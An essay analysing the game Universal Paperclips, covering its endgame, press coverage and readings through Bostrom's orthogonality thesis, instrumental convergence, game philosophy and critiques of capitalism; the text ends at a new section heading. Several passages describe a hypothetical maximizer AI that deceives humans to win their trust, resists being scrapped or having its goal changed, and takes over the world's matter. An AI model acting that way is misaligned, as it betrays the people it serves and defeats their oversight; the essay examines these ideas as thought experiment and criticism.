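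With 225,000 creativity, the player can name the battles. The names come from the Napoleonic Wars and include Austerlitz, Trafalgar and Waterloo. Victories then earn honor, which the player can use to raise the limit on trust. The first increase requires about 91,000 honor. A typical large victory brings 200, so the player would need more than 450 of them to earn that much from battles alone. Monuments are quicker: the Monument to the Driftwar Fallen brings 50,000 honor and requires 50 nonillion (5 × 10³¹) clips, at least as many as 8,000 Earths would yield. The player can also commission a Threnody for the Heroes, a lament that brings 10,000 honor each time and requires more resources with each repeat.

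Fighting Drifters lets the player raise the limit on trust and buy more of it, but more trust produces more Drifters. The late-game screen suggests that this can still be worthwhile, since the player there has lost five times as many probes to drift as to the Drifters' attacks.

The game doesn't explain what the Drifters want. A writer for Vice imagined them warning and evacuating the star systems in the player's path, while dying civilizations came to recognize the paperclip as a symbol of terror. The screen shows only the squares and the totals, and players never learn whether anyone else lives in the universe.

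### Counting to thirty septendecillion

For much of the third stage, the share of the universe explored stays at "0.000000000000%". Vice's writer says a friend had watched that figure for a long time before it suddenly moved, and that it reached 1% and then 20% over the next few hours.

The delay follows from the size of the universe, which holds enough matter for 3 × 10⁵⁵ clips. The last digit of the percentage changes only after the probes have explored as much matter as tens of trillions of Earths contain. If exploration keeps doubling, it takes about 40 doublings to go from the first visible digit to 1%, and fewer than seven more to reach 100%. The 0.0066% explored on the late-game screen is only about fourteen doublings from the end.

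50 Years of Text Games compares the game to *Powers of Ten*, a short film in which the view widens tenfold every ten seconds, from a picnic to the edge of the known universe. The game makes a similar jump in scale twice. The Earth yields between five and six octillion clips, and the universe contains as much matter as five to six octillion Earths. One planet is therefore about as small a part of the job in the third stage as one clip was in the second.

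Lantz could show such numbers because JavaScript stores them in something like scientific notation. Each number takes up 64 bits. One bit gives the sign, eleven give an exponent, and the other 52 give the digits. In base two, a positive number is

(1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

A larger exponent makes the number bigger without using more digits, but it also widens the gap between consecutive numbers the computer can store. That gap is 2^(exponent − 52). It grows from one to two at about nine quadrillion, so exact counting ends there. At the 97.7 quadrillion on the second-stage screen, the exponent is 56 and the gap is 16. The "Make Paperclip" button is still at the top of that screen, but adding one clip would no longer change the total.

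At 3 × 10⁵⁵ the exponent is 184, and the number is still far below the format's maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The screen shows the missing digits as a long row of zeros. Until production slows at the very end, they don't affect play, because the AI adds far more clips each second than the computer rounds off.

### Exile or the last inch of wire

When the AI has explored the whole universe and turned its matter into clips, a new item called "Message from the Emperor of Drift" appears in the list of research projects. It requires no resources, and clicking it brings up the next part of the message, which runs through seven boxes. "We speak to you from deep inside yourself," the Emperor tells the AI. The Drifters admit that they have lost the war but point out that the AI has lost its purpose, because it has no matter left to work with. They offer it exile in "a new world where you will continue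 to live with meaning and purpose" in return for what remains of this one.

The player can accept or reject the offer. Accepting restarts the game with a choice of two bonuses. The AI can use 300,000 operations to move to a nearby universe where demand for paperclips is 10% higher, or 300,000 creativity to move to a simulated universe where creativity accumulates 10% faster. Many incremental games let players trade their progress for a permanent advantage, a mechanic players call "prestige". In this game, restarting also brings people back, so the AI again has customers on Earth, along with one button and some wire.

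A paperclip maximizer might choose either ending. The old universe can yield comparatively few more clips, while a new one could supply another 3 × 10⁵⁵, so an AI that values clips wherever they are has a strong reason to accept. Yudkowsky's formula counts clips over the lifetime of "the universe", and an AI that cares only about the old universe would gain nothing by leaving. It would also leave its clips to the Drifters, who don't share its goal. The game doesn't establish which kind of AI the player has been.

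Rejecting the offer permanently eliminates value drift. The only matter left to use is the AI's own equipment, which the player dismantles in a fixed order. After releasing some memory, the AI takes apart the probes, then the drones, the factories, the system that ran the strategy tournaments, quantum computing, the processors and the rest of the memory. Nearly every step requires 100,000 operations, so the AI has to keep its processors and memory until the end. Dismantling quantum computing also removes the chance to restart by pushing operations down to −10,000.

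According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Disassemble the Swarm* page, dismantling the swarm removes the drone figures, the slider between work and thought, and the display of swarm gifts from the screen. Players with gifts left can still add processors and memory. Computing power was useful because it led to more clips, but now the AI can get more clips only by destroying it.

Vice's writer, who found the ending deeply moving, was left with 92 inches of wire and the button from the start of the game. Each click turned one inch of wire into one clip until the wire ran out and the total reached thirty septendecillion.

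## How the game spread and how the press described it

Lantz announced the game on Twitter on October 9, 2017. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* quotes his description, "you play an AI who makes paperclips". Vice writer Emanuel Maiberg opened the link on his phone in bed that night, played until two in the morning, and woke up around four to keep clicking. His article came out the next day, as did the first pieces in GamesBeat and Rock Paper Shotgun. On October 11, according to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, somebody created the players' wiki. By then so many people were playing that Lantz's site kept going down. The A.V. Club's *This game about watching a computer make paperclips* advised readers to keep reloading the page.

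About 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days, and most of them finished it. The total later reached two million, according to 50 Years of Text Games. Acclaimed Video Games' *Universal Paperclips (2017)* estimates that finishing takes about seven hours, so these early players must have spent well over a million hours on it.

Player counts do not measure understanding, because even people who finish the game can misread it. The interviewer for PCGamesInsider.biz described both endings but thought the player's drones fight and defeat "other galactic races". The enemies are in fact the Drifters, the player's former probes. Anyone who takes them for aliens will miss the game's connection to value drift.

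### Phones, lists and prizes

The game's popularity prompted Lantz to make a paid version for phones, which was on sale by November 19. AppUnwrapper, a mobile games site, tried *Universal Paperclips* in a phone's browser and found that it played well but stopped whenever it was off the screen. The writer understood that the app did the same. Stopping matters more in an incremental game than in most others, because players expect the numbers to rise while they do something else.

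*Universal Paperclips* costs $1.99 on Apple's App Store and has no advertisements or in-app purchases. The description quotes Business Insider calling the game a lesson in how AI "will make us unnecessary", which is not the lesson of Bostrom's example. Far fewer people have played on phones than in browsers, at least on Android. The app-data company MixRank counts 84,704 Android downloads, about one for every 24 people in Reed's total.

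The Verge included Universal Paperclips among the 15 best games of 2017, and Polygon ranked it 37th for the year. In their lists of the decade's best games, Polygon ranked it 67th and USgamer 91st. The copy of Polygon's decade list in Video Game Canon's *Polygon is Closing Out the 2010s With a Look Back* places it directly above Metal Gear Solid V, a big-budget spy game. Acclaimed Video Games, which combines such lists, ranks it 890th of all time.

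The Webby Awards (2018), which honor work on the internet, nominated *Universal Paperclips* for best strategy or simulation game. Its rivals included Hearthstone, a card game from the large studio Blizzard, and a Simpsons game from Electronic Arts. The organizers introduced the category with a joke about gamers producing paperclips "using artificial intelligence", although in Lantz's game the player is the artificial intelligence. The NYU Game Center's page on the game also lists a nomination for Indie Game of the Year at the Technical.ly Brooklyn awards.

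### Why people passed it on

Lantz made the game free so that as many people as possible would try it, and anyone with the link could start playing at once. Maiberg played it in the Twitter app's built-in browser, then stopped reading Twitter on his phone because he thought closing the page would erase his progress.

It was also easy to play at work. GamesBeat's reviewer, Stephanie Chan, thought the screen looked a bit like an Excel sheet. Players could leave the game running in one tab while they worked in another. One Business Insider writer who covered it admitted to being among many staff members there who were hooked.

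Lantz also credited good "meme weather", meaning that there was just enough public discussion of AI safety at the time. In December 2017, two months after the game's release, Meyer (2017) wrote in Fortune about research by the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI on training AI systems to learn what people want from their choices between two behaviors. The article called the paperclip maximizer "the famous example" of an AI that finds a monstrous way to achieve its goal. The game may have helped make the example famous.

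But a topical idea was not enough to make a game popular. Know Your Meme mentions another paperclip maximizer game from 2017, which Omar Rizwan wrote in Python for a game jam, an event where people make games quickly. The player also converts various materials into paperclips, but the game never found an audience like that of Lantz's game.

Lantz's game also had a surprise that people wanted others to discover for themselves. Kotaku's *There's A Game About Making Paperclips, And It's Good* described a "young paperclip startup" and said only that the game goes far beyond its original brief. GamesBeat and the British magazine ShortList also declined to spoil it. People could therefore recommend the game with a link and very few words.

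This secrecy made Bostrom's idea hard to explain, because the thought experiment gives away the plot. Writers who wanted to protect the surprise had a good reason to leave it out. Bailiwick Express' *A browser game about AI making paperclips* gave a spoiler warning, then in the next paragraph described an AI that turns most of the solar system, including humanity, into paperclips.

### What the articles told readers

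Two more early pieces explained the thought experiment in some detail: Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse*, by Bruno Dias, and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*. Business Insider had earlier published Matt Weinberger's *This addictive free paperclip game is also a terrifying lesson*, which didn't mention the thought experiment. GamesBeat also ran a guest article, *This paper clip sim will cause your next existential crisis*, by Jeremy Brand Yuan, who worked at a company that starts AI businesses.

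| Article | Explains the thought experiment? | Credits | Lesson beyond addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GamesBeat (Chan) | No | Nobody | In Lantz's words, what it is like to pursue an arbitrary goal |
| Rock Paper Shotgun | No | Nobody | The machine cares about nothing outside its task |
| Vice (Maiberg) | Yes, in a long quotation | Bostrom | Unsure what Lantz meant |
| The A.V. Club | Yes | Bostrom | An efficient AI without morals could harm people |
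| Vice (Dias) | Yes | Bostrom | A goal that seems harmless can threaten humanity |
| Business Insider (Weinberger) | No | Nobody | Automation may make people unnecessary |
| Business Insider (follow-up) | Yes | Bostrom | An AI need not be hostile to wipe people out |
| GamesBeat (Yuan) | Briefly | Bostrom | Progress may cost too much |
| Bailiwick Express | Yes | Bostrom | In Lantz's words, disaster is possible, not likely |
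| Kotaku | No | Nobody | None |

Six of the ten explained the idea, and all six credited Bostrom. None mentioned Yudkowsky's claim to have thought of it. Kotaku didn't tell readers that the player is an AI. ShortList called the player "the proud owner of a paperclip business", though it also reprinted Lantz's remarks to GamesBeat about playing as a disembodied intelligence.

Some writers drew lessons from the game before they had seen much of it. Weinberger had played for about three hours and made more than 700 million clips, but the AI was still picking stocks, so people were still in charge. Up to that point, the game is mostly about a business that needs less and less help from its owner. Weinberger took it as a warning that thinking machines could make people unnecessary to the economy, which is a much smaller problem than the one Bostrom described.

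Maiberg had made about 353 million clips and was worth around $50 million, which also puts him in the first stage. He saw the HypnoDrones as a way to increase demand. Yet his article contained the most complete version of the argument in any of the ten, quoting Bostrom on both of the AI's reasons for getting rid of people and on why almost any goal would lead to similar trouble. Maiberg still couldn't work out Lantz's point. He wondered whether the game was about the pointlessness of capitalism, a reading that other critics developed at length, and suspected he might be about to find something deeper, as he would have if he kept playing.

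Dias understood the ending better and summed up the danger as "our bodies are made out of matter and so are paperclips." He called this "a principle of dangerous orthogonality". But an AI's reason to take people apart comes from instrumental convergence, not from the orthogonality thesis alone. None of the ten articles used the term "instrumental convergence", although the passage in Maiberg's piece refers to "instrumental reasons".

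Other explanations changed the argument more. The A.V. Club attributed the danger to an AI with no need for "such silly things like emotion and morals". This is partly right, because the maximizer places no value on human life, but it doesn't explain why the AI would harm anyone.

The follow-up in Business Insider correctly reported that a superintelligence needn't be hostile to cause extinction, but it also suggested that the AI "might not realize" how much harm it was doing. Bostrom's AI would know about the harm and still have no reason to stop, so telling it would not solve the problem.

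Yuan wrote only one sentence about Bostrom, but he noticed, as the others did not, that the cures and world peace in the first stage were "less achievements and more check boxes to cross off" on the way to more paperclips. This is close to the distinction between means and final goals, and it matches what Lantz said he had planned. Yuan drew a broader conclusion about what people give up for progress and what progress is for. He said he was no AI doomsayer and that his job involved thinking about the ways AI would be awesome.

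Lantz thought many people misunderstood the thought experiment in another way. He told Bailiwick Express that he was an optimist, and that Bostrom's point was that a disaster is possible rather than likely. This fairly summarizes the orthogonality thesis, but instrumental convergence is a stronger claim about what most capable agents would tend to do. A person could think that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer and still expect a superintelligence with some other badly chosen goal to be dangerous.

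Lantz also told Bailiwick Express that he thought of the game as something like a piece of music, in which the words connect the numbers to the world. He valued the thought experiment partly as literature, and compared it to the short, strange stories of Jorge Luis Borges. Warning people about AI was not his main purpose, so journalists who presented the game as a warning were partly adding that purpose themselves.

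Mobile-games writers explained the idea too. TouchArcade described the AI that converts most of the solar system into paperclips to explain why players on Reddit were asking how to reach space. Rhizome, a digital art organization, compared the player to an amateur researcher who lets a confined AI use more and more processing power. The comparison suits the first stage, but it puts the player on the side of the humans, while Lantz's announcement had put the player on the AI's side.

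### The game in 2025 and 2026

The browser version of *Universal Paperclips* was still free in September 2026, and its page linked to the phone versions and a shop selling T-shirts. In December 2025 the developers fixed a bug that had been crashing the Android version for many players, and apologized for taking so long to find it.

When PCGamesInsider.biz interviewed Lantz in 2017, it introduced him through Drop7, his most successful game until then. Kotzer reviewed his new word game, Towers of Babble, for Kotaku in November 2026, in *Universal Paperclips Creator Blends Scrabble And Strategy In Towers Of Babble* (Kotzer, 2026). Kotzer called Lantz "best known for" *Universal Paperclips*, which he described as an "absurdist industrial simulator". Neither that description nor Kotaku's original article mentioned AI.

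The magazine Killscreen gave the idea more space when it recommended the game on September 4, 2026. In *Universal Paperclips Turns AI Doom Into a Meditation*, Warren (2026) credited Bostrom and introduced the game as a way to play his thought experiment. The summary described six hours of "quiet acquisition" and added that the joke from 2017 "plays differently now". Warren could treat the connection between AI and paperclips as an old joke that had become more serious, whereas readers in 2017 had often needed it explained.

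People have also used the game to explain the thought experiment. In *Human extinction from alignment problems*, a comment in a May 2023 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Wheeler (2023) argued that the AI of the time would not cause human extinction but that later systems might. Wheeler worried that computers do what people tell them, which isn't always what people mean, and gave the paperclip maximizer as the example, with a link to Lantz's game.

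Know Your Meme's entry on the paperclip maximizer describes Lantz's game in its section on games. Unlike most popular explanations, the entry names instrumental convergence as the reason the AI would use up all resources. However, it wrongly presents a passage about an AI that worries about being switched off as part of Bostrom's 2003 paper.

Other explainers introduce the idea without the game. In September 2026, eight days after Killscreen's recommendation, the popular science site IFLScience published *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips*. IFLScience warned in the full headline that such an AI "could end up killing us all", and added in the subheading that an AI doesn't have to be evil to do this. Neither mentioned Lantz or his game, which Business Insider had used to make the same point in 2017.

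## The view that playing shows what it is to have an arbitrary goal

Lantz told PCGamesInsider.biz that he wanted the game to be a bit of "playable philosophy", which would give people first-hand experience of pursuing an arbitrary goal "with all your imagination and creativity and cleverness". On this view, players learn about an intelligent mind with a worthless goal by pursuing such a goal themselves for a few hours. Lantz did not think of the game mainly as a warning about AI.

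If Lantz is right, playing could make the orthogonality thesis easier to believe than an essay can. It might persuade people who doubt that a very intelligent system could care only about paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) disputes parts of the thesis but accepts that an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, could have such a goal. It attributes the disbelief to people having dealt only with human minds, which evolution shaped. In Lantz's account, the player is a human example of a mind with an arbitrary goal.

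### An intelligent person and a worthless number

Lantz explained the idea most fully in *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator. "You're not stupid, you're intelligent," he said of the player, who is nevertheless "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". People want the number in a clicker game to go up because that is fun and because it is how the game works, not for any outside reason. For Lantz, the thought experiment is likewise about intelligence attached to an absurd or valueless goal. He had already decided to make a clicker game when he thought of the paperclip theme, which immediately struck him as a perfect fit.

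He also described how a person comes to have such a goal. Someone who has never played World of Warcraft doesn't want a special mount, an animal for their character to ride. Lantz picks up a new game partly to find out what it would be like to want something like that. "I want to want it," he said. The AI in Bostrom's example also gets its goal from outside, from its programmers, but it does not seek one out as Lantz does.

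Lantz hopes for what he calls a "double movement". First the player becomes absorbed in the game and completely devoted to a goal that somebody else invented. Then the player steps back, finds this interesting, and wonders what else in life is like it, such as checking a bank account or Twitter. Lantz compares this to looking at a painting. People look at things all day while doing something else, but in front of a painting they concentrate on looking, and can then notice how their own vision works. He wants games to help people notice how they pursue goals in the same way.

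The interviewer asked whether the average player learns this from the game. Lantz replied, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." He drew on his own experience of the games he had valued most. Maiberg, the Vice writer who lost sleep over the game, is a mixed case because he stepped back to ask what Lantz meant by it but couldn't tell.

### Feeling the size of a number

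Lantz also believes that clicker games let players feel exponential growth and, as he told PCGamesInsider.biz, massive differences in scale. This would make the paperclip argument easier to accept, because people may find it hard to believe that a small office-supply business could end up using whole planets.

Players probably do get a feeling for growth, but scale is harder to feel. The number of digits in a total *N* is

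digits = log₁₀(N), rounded down, + 1

so the total has to grow tenfold to gain one digit. On the screen, exponential growth therefore looks like a row of digits that gets longer at a steady pace. Schmalzer compares the nine-digit total at the end of the first stage with the fifty-six-digit total at the end of the game. The row is about six times as long, while the number is roughly 10⁴⁷ times as large.

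Players feel the growth through how long each part of the game takes. The third stage stays at 0% explored for so long that anyone who used that wait to predict the rest of the stage would be badly wrong. An essay can explain this in a sentence, but playing through it is more convincing. But the experience would be much the same if the number counted cookies, so it isn't evidence about whether an intelligent mind could have a pointless goal.

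### Yudkowsky's approval

Yudkowsky, one of the people most responsible for the thought experiment, liked the game. 50 Years of Text Games quotes his comment for Wired that the game excels at making people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". He also thought it was probably right about the core of what a superintelligence would be like. He pointed out that the AI is strategic. It builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready, and it is too smart to get into a long fight with the humans.

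This is praise for the plot, but the player's experience can be quite different. The rules enforce the AI's patience, since a player cannot release the drones at 60 points of trust. First-time players may not know they are waiting for anything. The game introduces the drones as brand ambassadors, so these players can carry out the whole deception without intending to deceive anyone. People who play a second time know what the drones do. When they cure cancer to win trust that they mean to betray, they are thinking much more like the AI Yudkowsky described.

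Yudkowsky and Lantz also seem to disagree about how strange the experience is. Lantz thought people knew this state of mind from every game that had absorbed them, whereas Yudkowsky thought Universal Paperclips showed them something alien. Both could be right if pursuing an arbitrary goal is familiar but a mind with nothing else in it is strange.

### Thinking like the computer

Schmalzer makes the most detailed argument that the player and the AI become alike. He begins by noting that in a video game the computer acts too. If someone playing Super Mario Bros. puts the controller down, the enemies keep walking and the clock keeps running. The code determines what the enemies and the clock do, so players have to adapt to its rules. Schmalzer quotes the scholar Ted Friedman, who called the result thinking like a computer.

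Schmalzer next uses Jonas Linderoth's distinction between a game's system (its rules and mechanics) and its guise (the fiction laid over them). The system of *Super Mario Bros.* is software, but its guise is a plumber in a magical kingdom, which draws attention away from the computer. In *Universal Paperclips*, the guise is also a computer. The player adapts to a program's logic while playing the part of a program, and Schmalzer thinks this creates a deeper connection with the machine.

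Schmalzer finds support in small details of the screen. Lemonade Stand (1979), a business game with similar economics, opens with "Hi!" and puts the player in charge of a stand in a small town. Lantz's game opens with ">Welcome to Universal Paperclips". Early personal computers and text adventures such as Zork displayed the > symbol to prompt the user for a command. In Lantz's game the player can't type anything, because the computer has already filled in the line. Schmalzer also argues that the figures on the screen represent the AI's picture of the world, which includes only what helps it make clips. This would explain why people appear only as numbers.

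Schmalzer then draws on Natasha Dow Schüll's 2012 study of slot-machine gamblers, who used the phrase "machine zone" for a trance in which they lost awareness of their worries and even their bodies. Some felt they had merged with the machine and were watching it play by itself. Incremental games have a similar steady rhythm and take as little effort, and the excitement doesn't wear off because the numbers rise faster and faster. As the game automates more of the work, it becomes hard to tell whether the player or the computer is playing, and both are under the same instruction, to make paperclips. Schmalzer concludes, "Computer and player both become the Paperclip Maximizer."

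Schmalzer qualifies this at the end of the paper. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger and on Bogost, the author of Cow Clicker, he argues that nobody can directly experience what it is to be another thing. The player sees words, buttons and figures that Lantz designed for human eyes, and a real AI wouldn't need them to read its own memory. A game without them might represent the machine more accurately, but nobody could play it. Schmalzer concludes that player and computer "withdraw from each other", and that players instead reflect on their own relationship with computers.

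Another difficulty is that following a rule differs from pursuing a goal. An AutoClipper follows the rule "make paperclips", and would keep following it while someone took it away to be scrapped. A paperclip maximizer would try to prevent that, and would also stop making clips for a year if the pause led to more of them later. A player in the machine zone is more like the AutoClipper, while Lantz's player, who uses imagination and cleverness, is more like the maximizer. Most people probably alternate between the two, clicking in a daze and then planning whether to buy a processor or more memory. Only the planning has much to do with the orthogonality thesis, which is about skill at planning.

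The trance does not have to be complete, either. A friend who was playing sent the writer for Rhizome late-night text messages, including "I can cure cancer soon" and "my eyes hurt". The friend was speaking as the AI in the first and as a tired player in the second.

### A goal that the player can drop

Philosophers of games have asked what it means to take on a goal temporarily. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, starts from Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Marathon runners, for example, want to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there. Nguyen calls taking on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle "striving play". Striving players choose an end because of the means it will put them through, which reverses the usual practice of choosing means to reach an end.

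Much of this supports Lantz. Nguyen argues that during play, winning has to work much like a final goal. He tells the story of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept offering his father free cash to stay in the game. The boy openly treated winning as a way to have fun, a purpose most players have to put out of their minds. Anyone who always reasoned like this would avoid checkmate whenever a chess game was going well, and would never feel absorbed in a desperate struggle.

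Nguyen also denies that players are only pretending. Someone playing Super Mario Bros. may imagine wanting to rescue the princess, who doesn't exist, but they really do want to win, and winning is a fact about the real world. The paperclips in Lantz's game are like the princess, because players don't really want 30 septendecillion of them. They want the number to go up, or to see what happens next. These goals are real and fairly arbitrary, but they differ from the AI's goal of making paperclips.

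Most players and a paperclip maximizer would have different reasons not to cheat. A player who knows a little JavaScript could use the browser's developer tools to enter a bigger total, but for most players this would skip the struggle they came for. An AI whose goal was actual paperclips would leave the counter alone because a false total adds no clips.

The biggest difference is that the player also cares about other things. In Nguyen's account, a player sets up a temporary agent inside a lasting one, and the lasting one checks every so often whether the game is still fun. A fire alarm or a text from a friend in distress is enough to end the game. The wish to win then fades, as it does when a party host sees that charades is making everyone miserable and gives it up.

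Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. Camp, discussing this theory, repeats one way to recognize them: people can give up a disposable end without serious damage to their lasting values or their sense of who they are. A paperclip maximizer could not give up its goal this way because it has no lasting values other than making paperclips.

The phone version's tagline was "You won't be able to stop", but Reed responds in *50 Years of Text Games* that the point was that players could stop.

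Players also keep their human values while they play. Vice's writer thought that people who play "become something like its AI protagonist", blind to nearly everything except one goal. Yet the same writer described being slightly scared by the destruction while cackling at its audacity, and then feeling fear and grief while taking apart the drones and processors at the end. This ending affected the writer most, but a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to grieve for machines it had valued only as a means.

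Players can also set their values aside easily because nothing real is at stake. No patients depend on the game's cure for cancer, and no one dies when the player releases the HypnoDrones. Converting the universe into paperclips in the game therefore does not show that an arbitrary goal can override a person's concern for human life.

### What a maximizer would do if it stepped back

These differences leave a gap in the argument from play to AI. An intelligent player can plan well for a worthless goal, but does so for the sensible reason that it is fun. A skeptic could say that a mind without such a reason would see that the goal was pointless and give it up.

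The best reply is that planning for a goal doesn't depend on the reason for having it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a civilization that gets paid for every paperclip. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that the planner has to predict how many paperclips each course of action would make, and that this prediction is the same whatever the reason for wanting them.

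A player with 60 points of trust who has to choose between processors and memory faces the same problem whether they are playing for fun, for wages or to win a bet. The script by metanomial has to solve it too, though it has no motive. Fun explains why people open and close the game, but not how they decide what to buy in it.

Playing gives some support to the claim that a mind can be good at pursuing a worthless goal, but much less to the claim that such a mind would keep the goal after thinking it over. The Arbital entry supports the second claim with a different example. Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he judges the pill by his current values and can foresee the murders. A paperclip maximizer would usually refuse a change of goal for the same reason. It can still question its factories, its plans and even its own design,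 but it judges them all by how many paperclips they will produce. A player who steps back from the game can also consider sleep, friends and whether the game has become boring.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They take the argument to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a goal. If so, the premises don't together support the conclusion, and using the word in the same sense in both would make at least one of them false. They still think a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people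 designed or used it badly.

The distinction fits Lantz's players. During a session they mostly use instrumental intelligence, but they can also ask whether the session is worth having. An AI might need that wider ability before it could escape human control, and an AI that had it might question its goal of making paperclips. The Arbital entry replies that the definition of intelligence doesn't matter here, because a machine that can build Dyson spheres, huge structures that collect the energy of stars, is just as powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. But this assumes that skill at finding means is enough to build them, which is true in the game because Lantz wrote the rules that way.

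According to the Arbital entry, the thesis could be wrong, and it would count against the thesis if minds had some special difficulty keeping a strange goal while reflecting on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more skeptical, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so a paperclip maximizer could be both possible and very unlikely. Playing the game can't show how unlikely, because every player is a product of evolution who already had many values before adopting the game's goal.

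Lantz told Y Combinator that a game's value comes from the gap between the simulation and the real thing, and he never tried to make players and AI identical. A painting of a horse should look like a horse in some ways, but it shouldn't need feeding. By that standard, it doesn't matter that players can stop, since stepping back from the game was half of what he hoped they would do. A player who closes the tab at two in the morning has weighed paperclips against sleep, whereas a paperclip maximizer would shut down for the night only if it expected to make more paperclips that way.

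## The view that the game is about markets, metrics and compulsion

Lantz hoped that players who stepped back from the game would wonder what else in their lives was like it. Several critics thought of companies and markets, social media, the scores that people live by, or their own trouble closing the browser tab. For them, the game is really about people, and the AI is mostly a way to explore that subject.

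### A paperclip company without the AI

The first stage supports this reading best, because most of what the AI does there is ordinary business. A writer for HackerNoon treated it as a short history of industry. In that account, making clips by hand recalled the pin factory Adam Smith used to illustrate specialization, the AutoClippers represented Fordism, and the cash gifts to the supervisors represented lobbying. Yuan, in GamesBeat, compared the game to FinGame, a browser game from a college finance class. Both were about managing a business in an unpredictable market, but FinGame had bored him.

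People had described companies as paperclip maximizers before Lantz made the game. A 2013 post, Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, describes an imaginary AI dedicated to profit. For a long time its best strategy was to invent things that improved people's lives, so profit and human welfare were closely aligned, though never identical. Then it found that it could reshape the world to suit itself. Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) summarizes a similar argument by the science fiction writer Charles Stross, that corporations pursue profit as blindly as a paperclip maximizer pursues clips and have already transformed the world we live in. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thought the market as a whole was becoming the rogue AI that people fear. Mike Loukides drew on both men in *Maximizing paper clips*, published by O'Reilly, and warned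 that economic optimization might make the planet uninhabitable long before anyone can build a paperclip AI.

Players soon connected the game with capitalism. 50 Years of Text Games quotes a critic who found the parallel "hard to escape" and described financial markets as a distributed intelligence that nobody controls.

Sam Adler-Bell developed the parallel furthest in *Would Marx beat Engels at Fortnite?*, his Outline review of a book about video games and capitalism. He called *Universal Paperclips* the best video game he had ever played. He accepted that it illustrates the orthogonality thesis, then applied the thesis to capital, which is said to serve people but has a purpose "to which human wellbeing is orthogonal". In his view, that purpose is growth, and even individual capitalists cannot divert the system from it.

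Adler-Bell also used the experience of playing as evidence. He cited Michael Burawoy, an ethnographer who studied factory workers on piece rates. The workers made a game of meeting their quotas, and by trying to win it they came to accept the rules that set the quotas. A player deciding whether to charge 24 or 25 cents has likewise stopped asking whether the world needs more paperclips. Adler-Bell asked himself why he was doing sums to raise his output, when he hates math and already knew the pointless result from the title. The comparison is limited because a player who rejects the rules can close the page and lose nothing, whereas Burawoy's workers needed their wages.

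The critic in Rhizome agreed with others that the thought experiment is "a horror story about accumulation". Early in the game, players have to retrain themselves to maximize clips rather than wealth. The critic thought this made little difference, since players still generate numbers and turn the universe into a private factory. Bostrom had lightly criticized the race between companies and governments to build AI, but the critic complained that he never addressed the economic system behind it.

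The same critic also doubted the AI story itself, questioning whether such a capable machine would misinterpret what its makers wanted, or destroy people when they were so useful to it. The first doubt misses Bostrom's point, because his AI could understand its makers perfectly and still want paperclips. The second fits the first stage of the game fairly well, since the AI cultivates people as customers and supervisors while it needs them, but it later uses their atoms as raw material.

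Two other writers treat the paperclip maximizer as a description of the people who worry about it. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) repeats a remark by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes an essay by Nicholas Carr on the site New Cartographies. Carr reads Bostrom's story as a fable about the people who make AIs. He argues that they are the maximizers and AI is the paperclip, because they are harvesting the world's resources to optimize AI.

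### Customers, rivals and staff

A real paperclip company would switch to staplers if they were more profitable. It makes paperclips for profit, which depends on living customers with money, so releasing the HypnoDrones would ruin it. When the player releases them, the dollar figures disappear from the screen and the game loses most of its resemblance to a business. An AI that maximized a number in a bank account might manage without customers, but a company's owners want to spend the money on something.

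Companies also carry out every instruction from the top through employees, who care about other things and can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. Lantz's AI has no employees. O'Reilly concedes this difference when he writes that the market isn't yet intelligent or autonomous and "still depends on its partnership with humans".

The law hardly appears either. The AI buys its biggest rival and gains a full monopoly, and no regulator objects. The HackerNoon article has to assume an inattentive government and outdated monopoly laws to explain this. Real governments sometimes fail in this way, so the scene works as satire, but a company that wants a monopoly usually has to fight for it in court.

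Competition both restrains companies and pushes them to keep growing. A company can't raise its prices or cut its quality very far without losing customers to another, but an owner who decides that the firm has made enough may lose the business to one who hasn't. This pressure to grow makes both Adler-Bell's claim that capitalists can't divert capitalism and Carr's picture of a race to build AI much more plausible. Neither depends on anyone wanting growth or AI for its own sake. In Lantz's game, the most dangerous period begins after the AI has got rid of its rivals. The game is therefore a better picture of one unchecked company than of a market, though most of these critics want to criticize markets.

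The capitalism reading is compatible with the AI reading, and Adler-Bell saw no conflict between them. Companies seek money, political influence and their own survival because all three help them make a profit, whatever they sell. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, so anyone who finds the critics convincing has a reason to take Bostrom's argument more seriously.

Chiang's remark could be the start of a real disagreement. If people expect a superintelligence to grab resources only because they have spent their lives among companies that do, a machine from outside that world might behave differently. But Bostrom doesn't mention markets in his argument, which requires an agent that plans ahead, a goal without a natural stopping point and resources that help with the goal. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show which of these a real AI would lack, and the backgrounds of the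 people who proposed the argument don't settle that.

The readings lead to different remedies. Taxes, strikes, boycotts and antitrust suits can restrain a company because it needs workers and customers. In the game, people have that kind of power over the AI only until it releases the drones.

### The ending as a story about wanting

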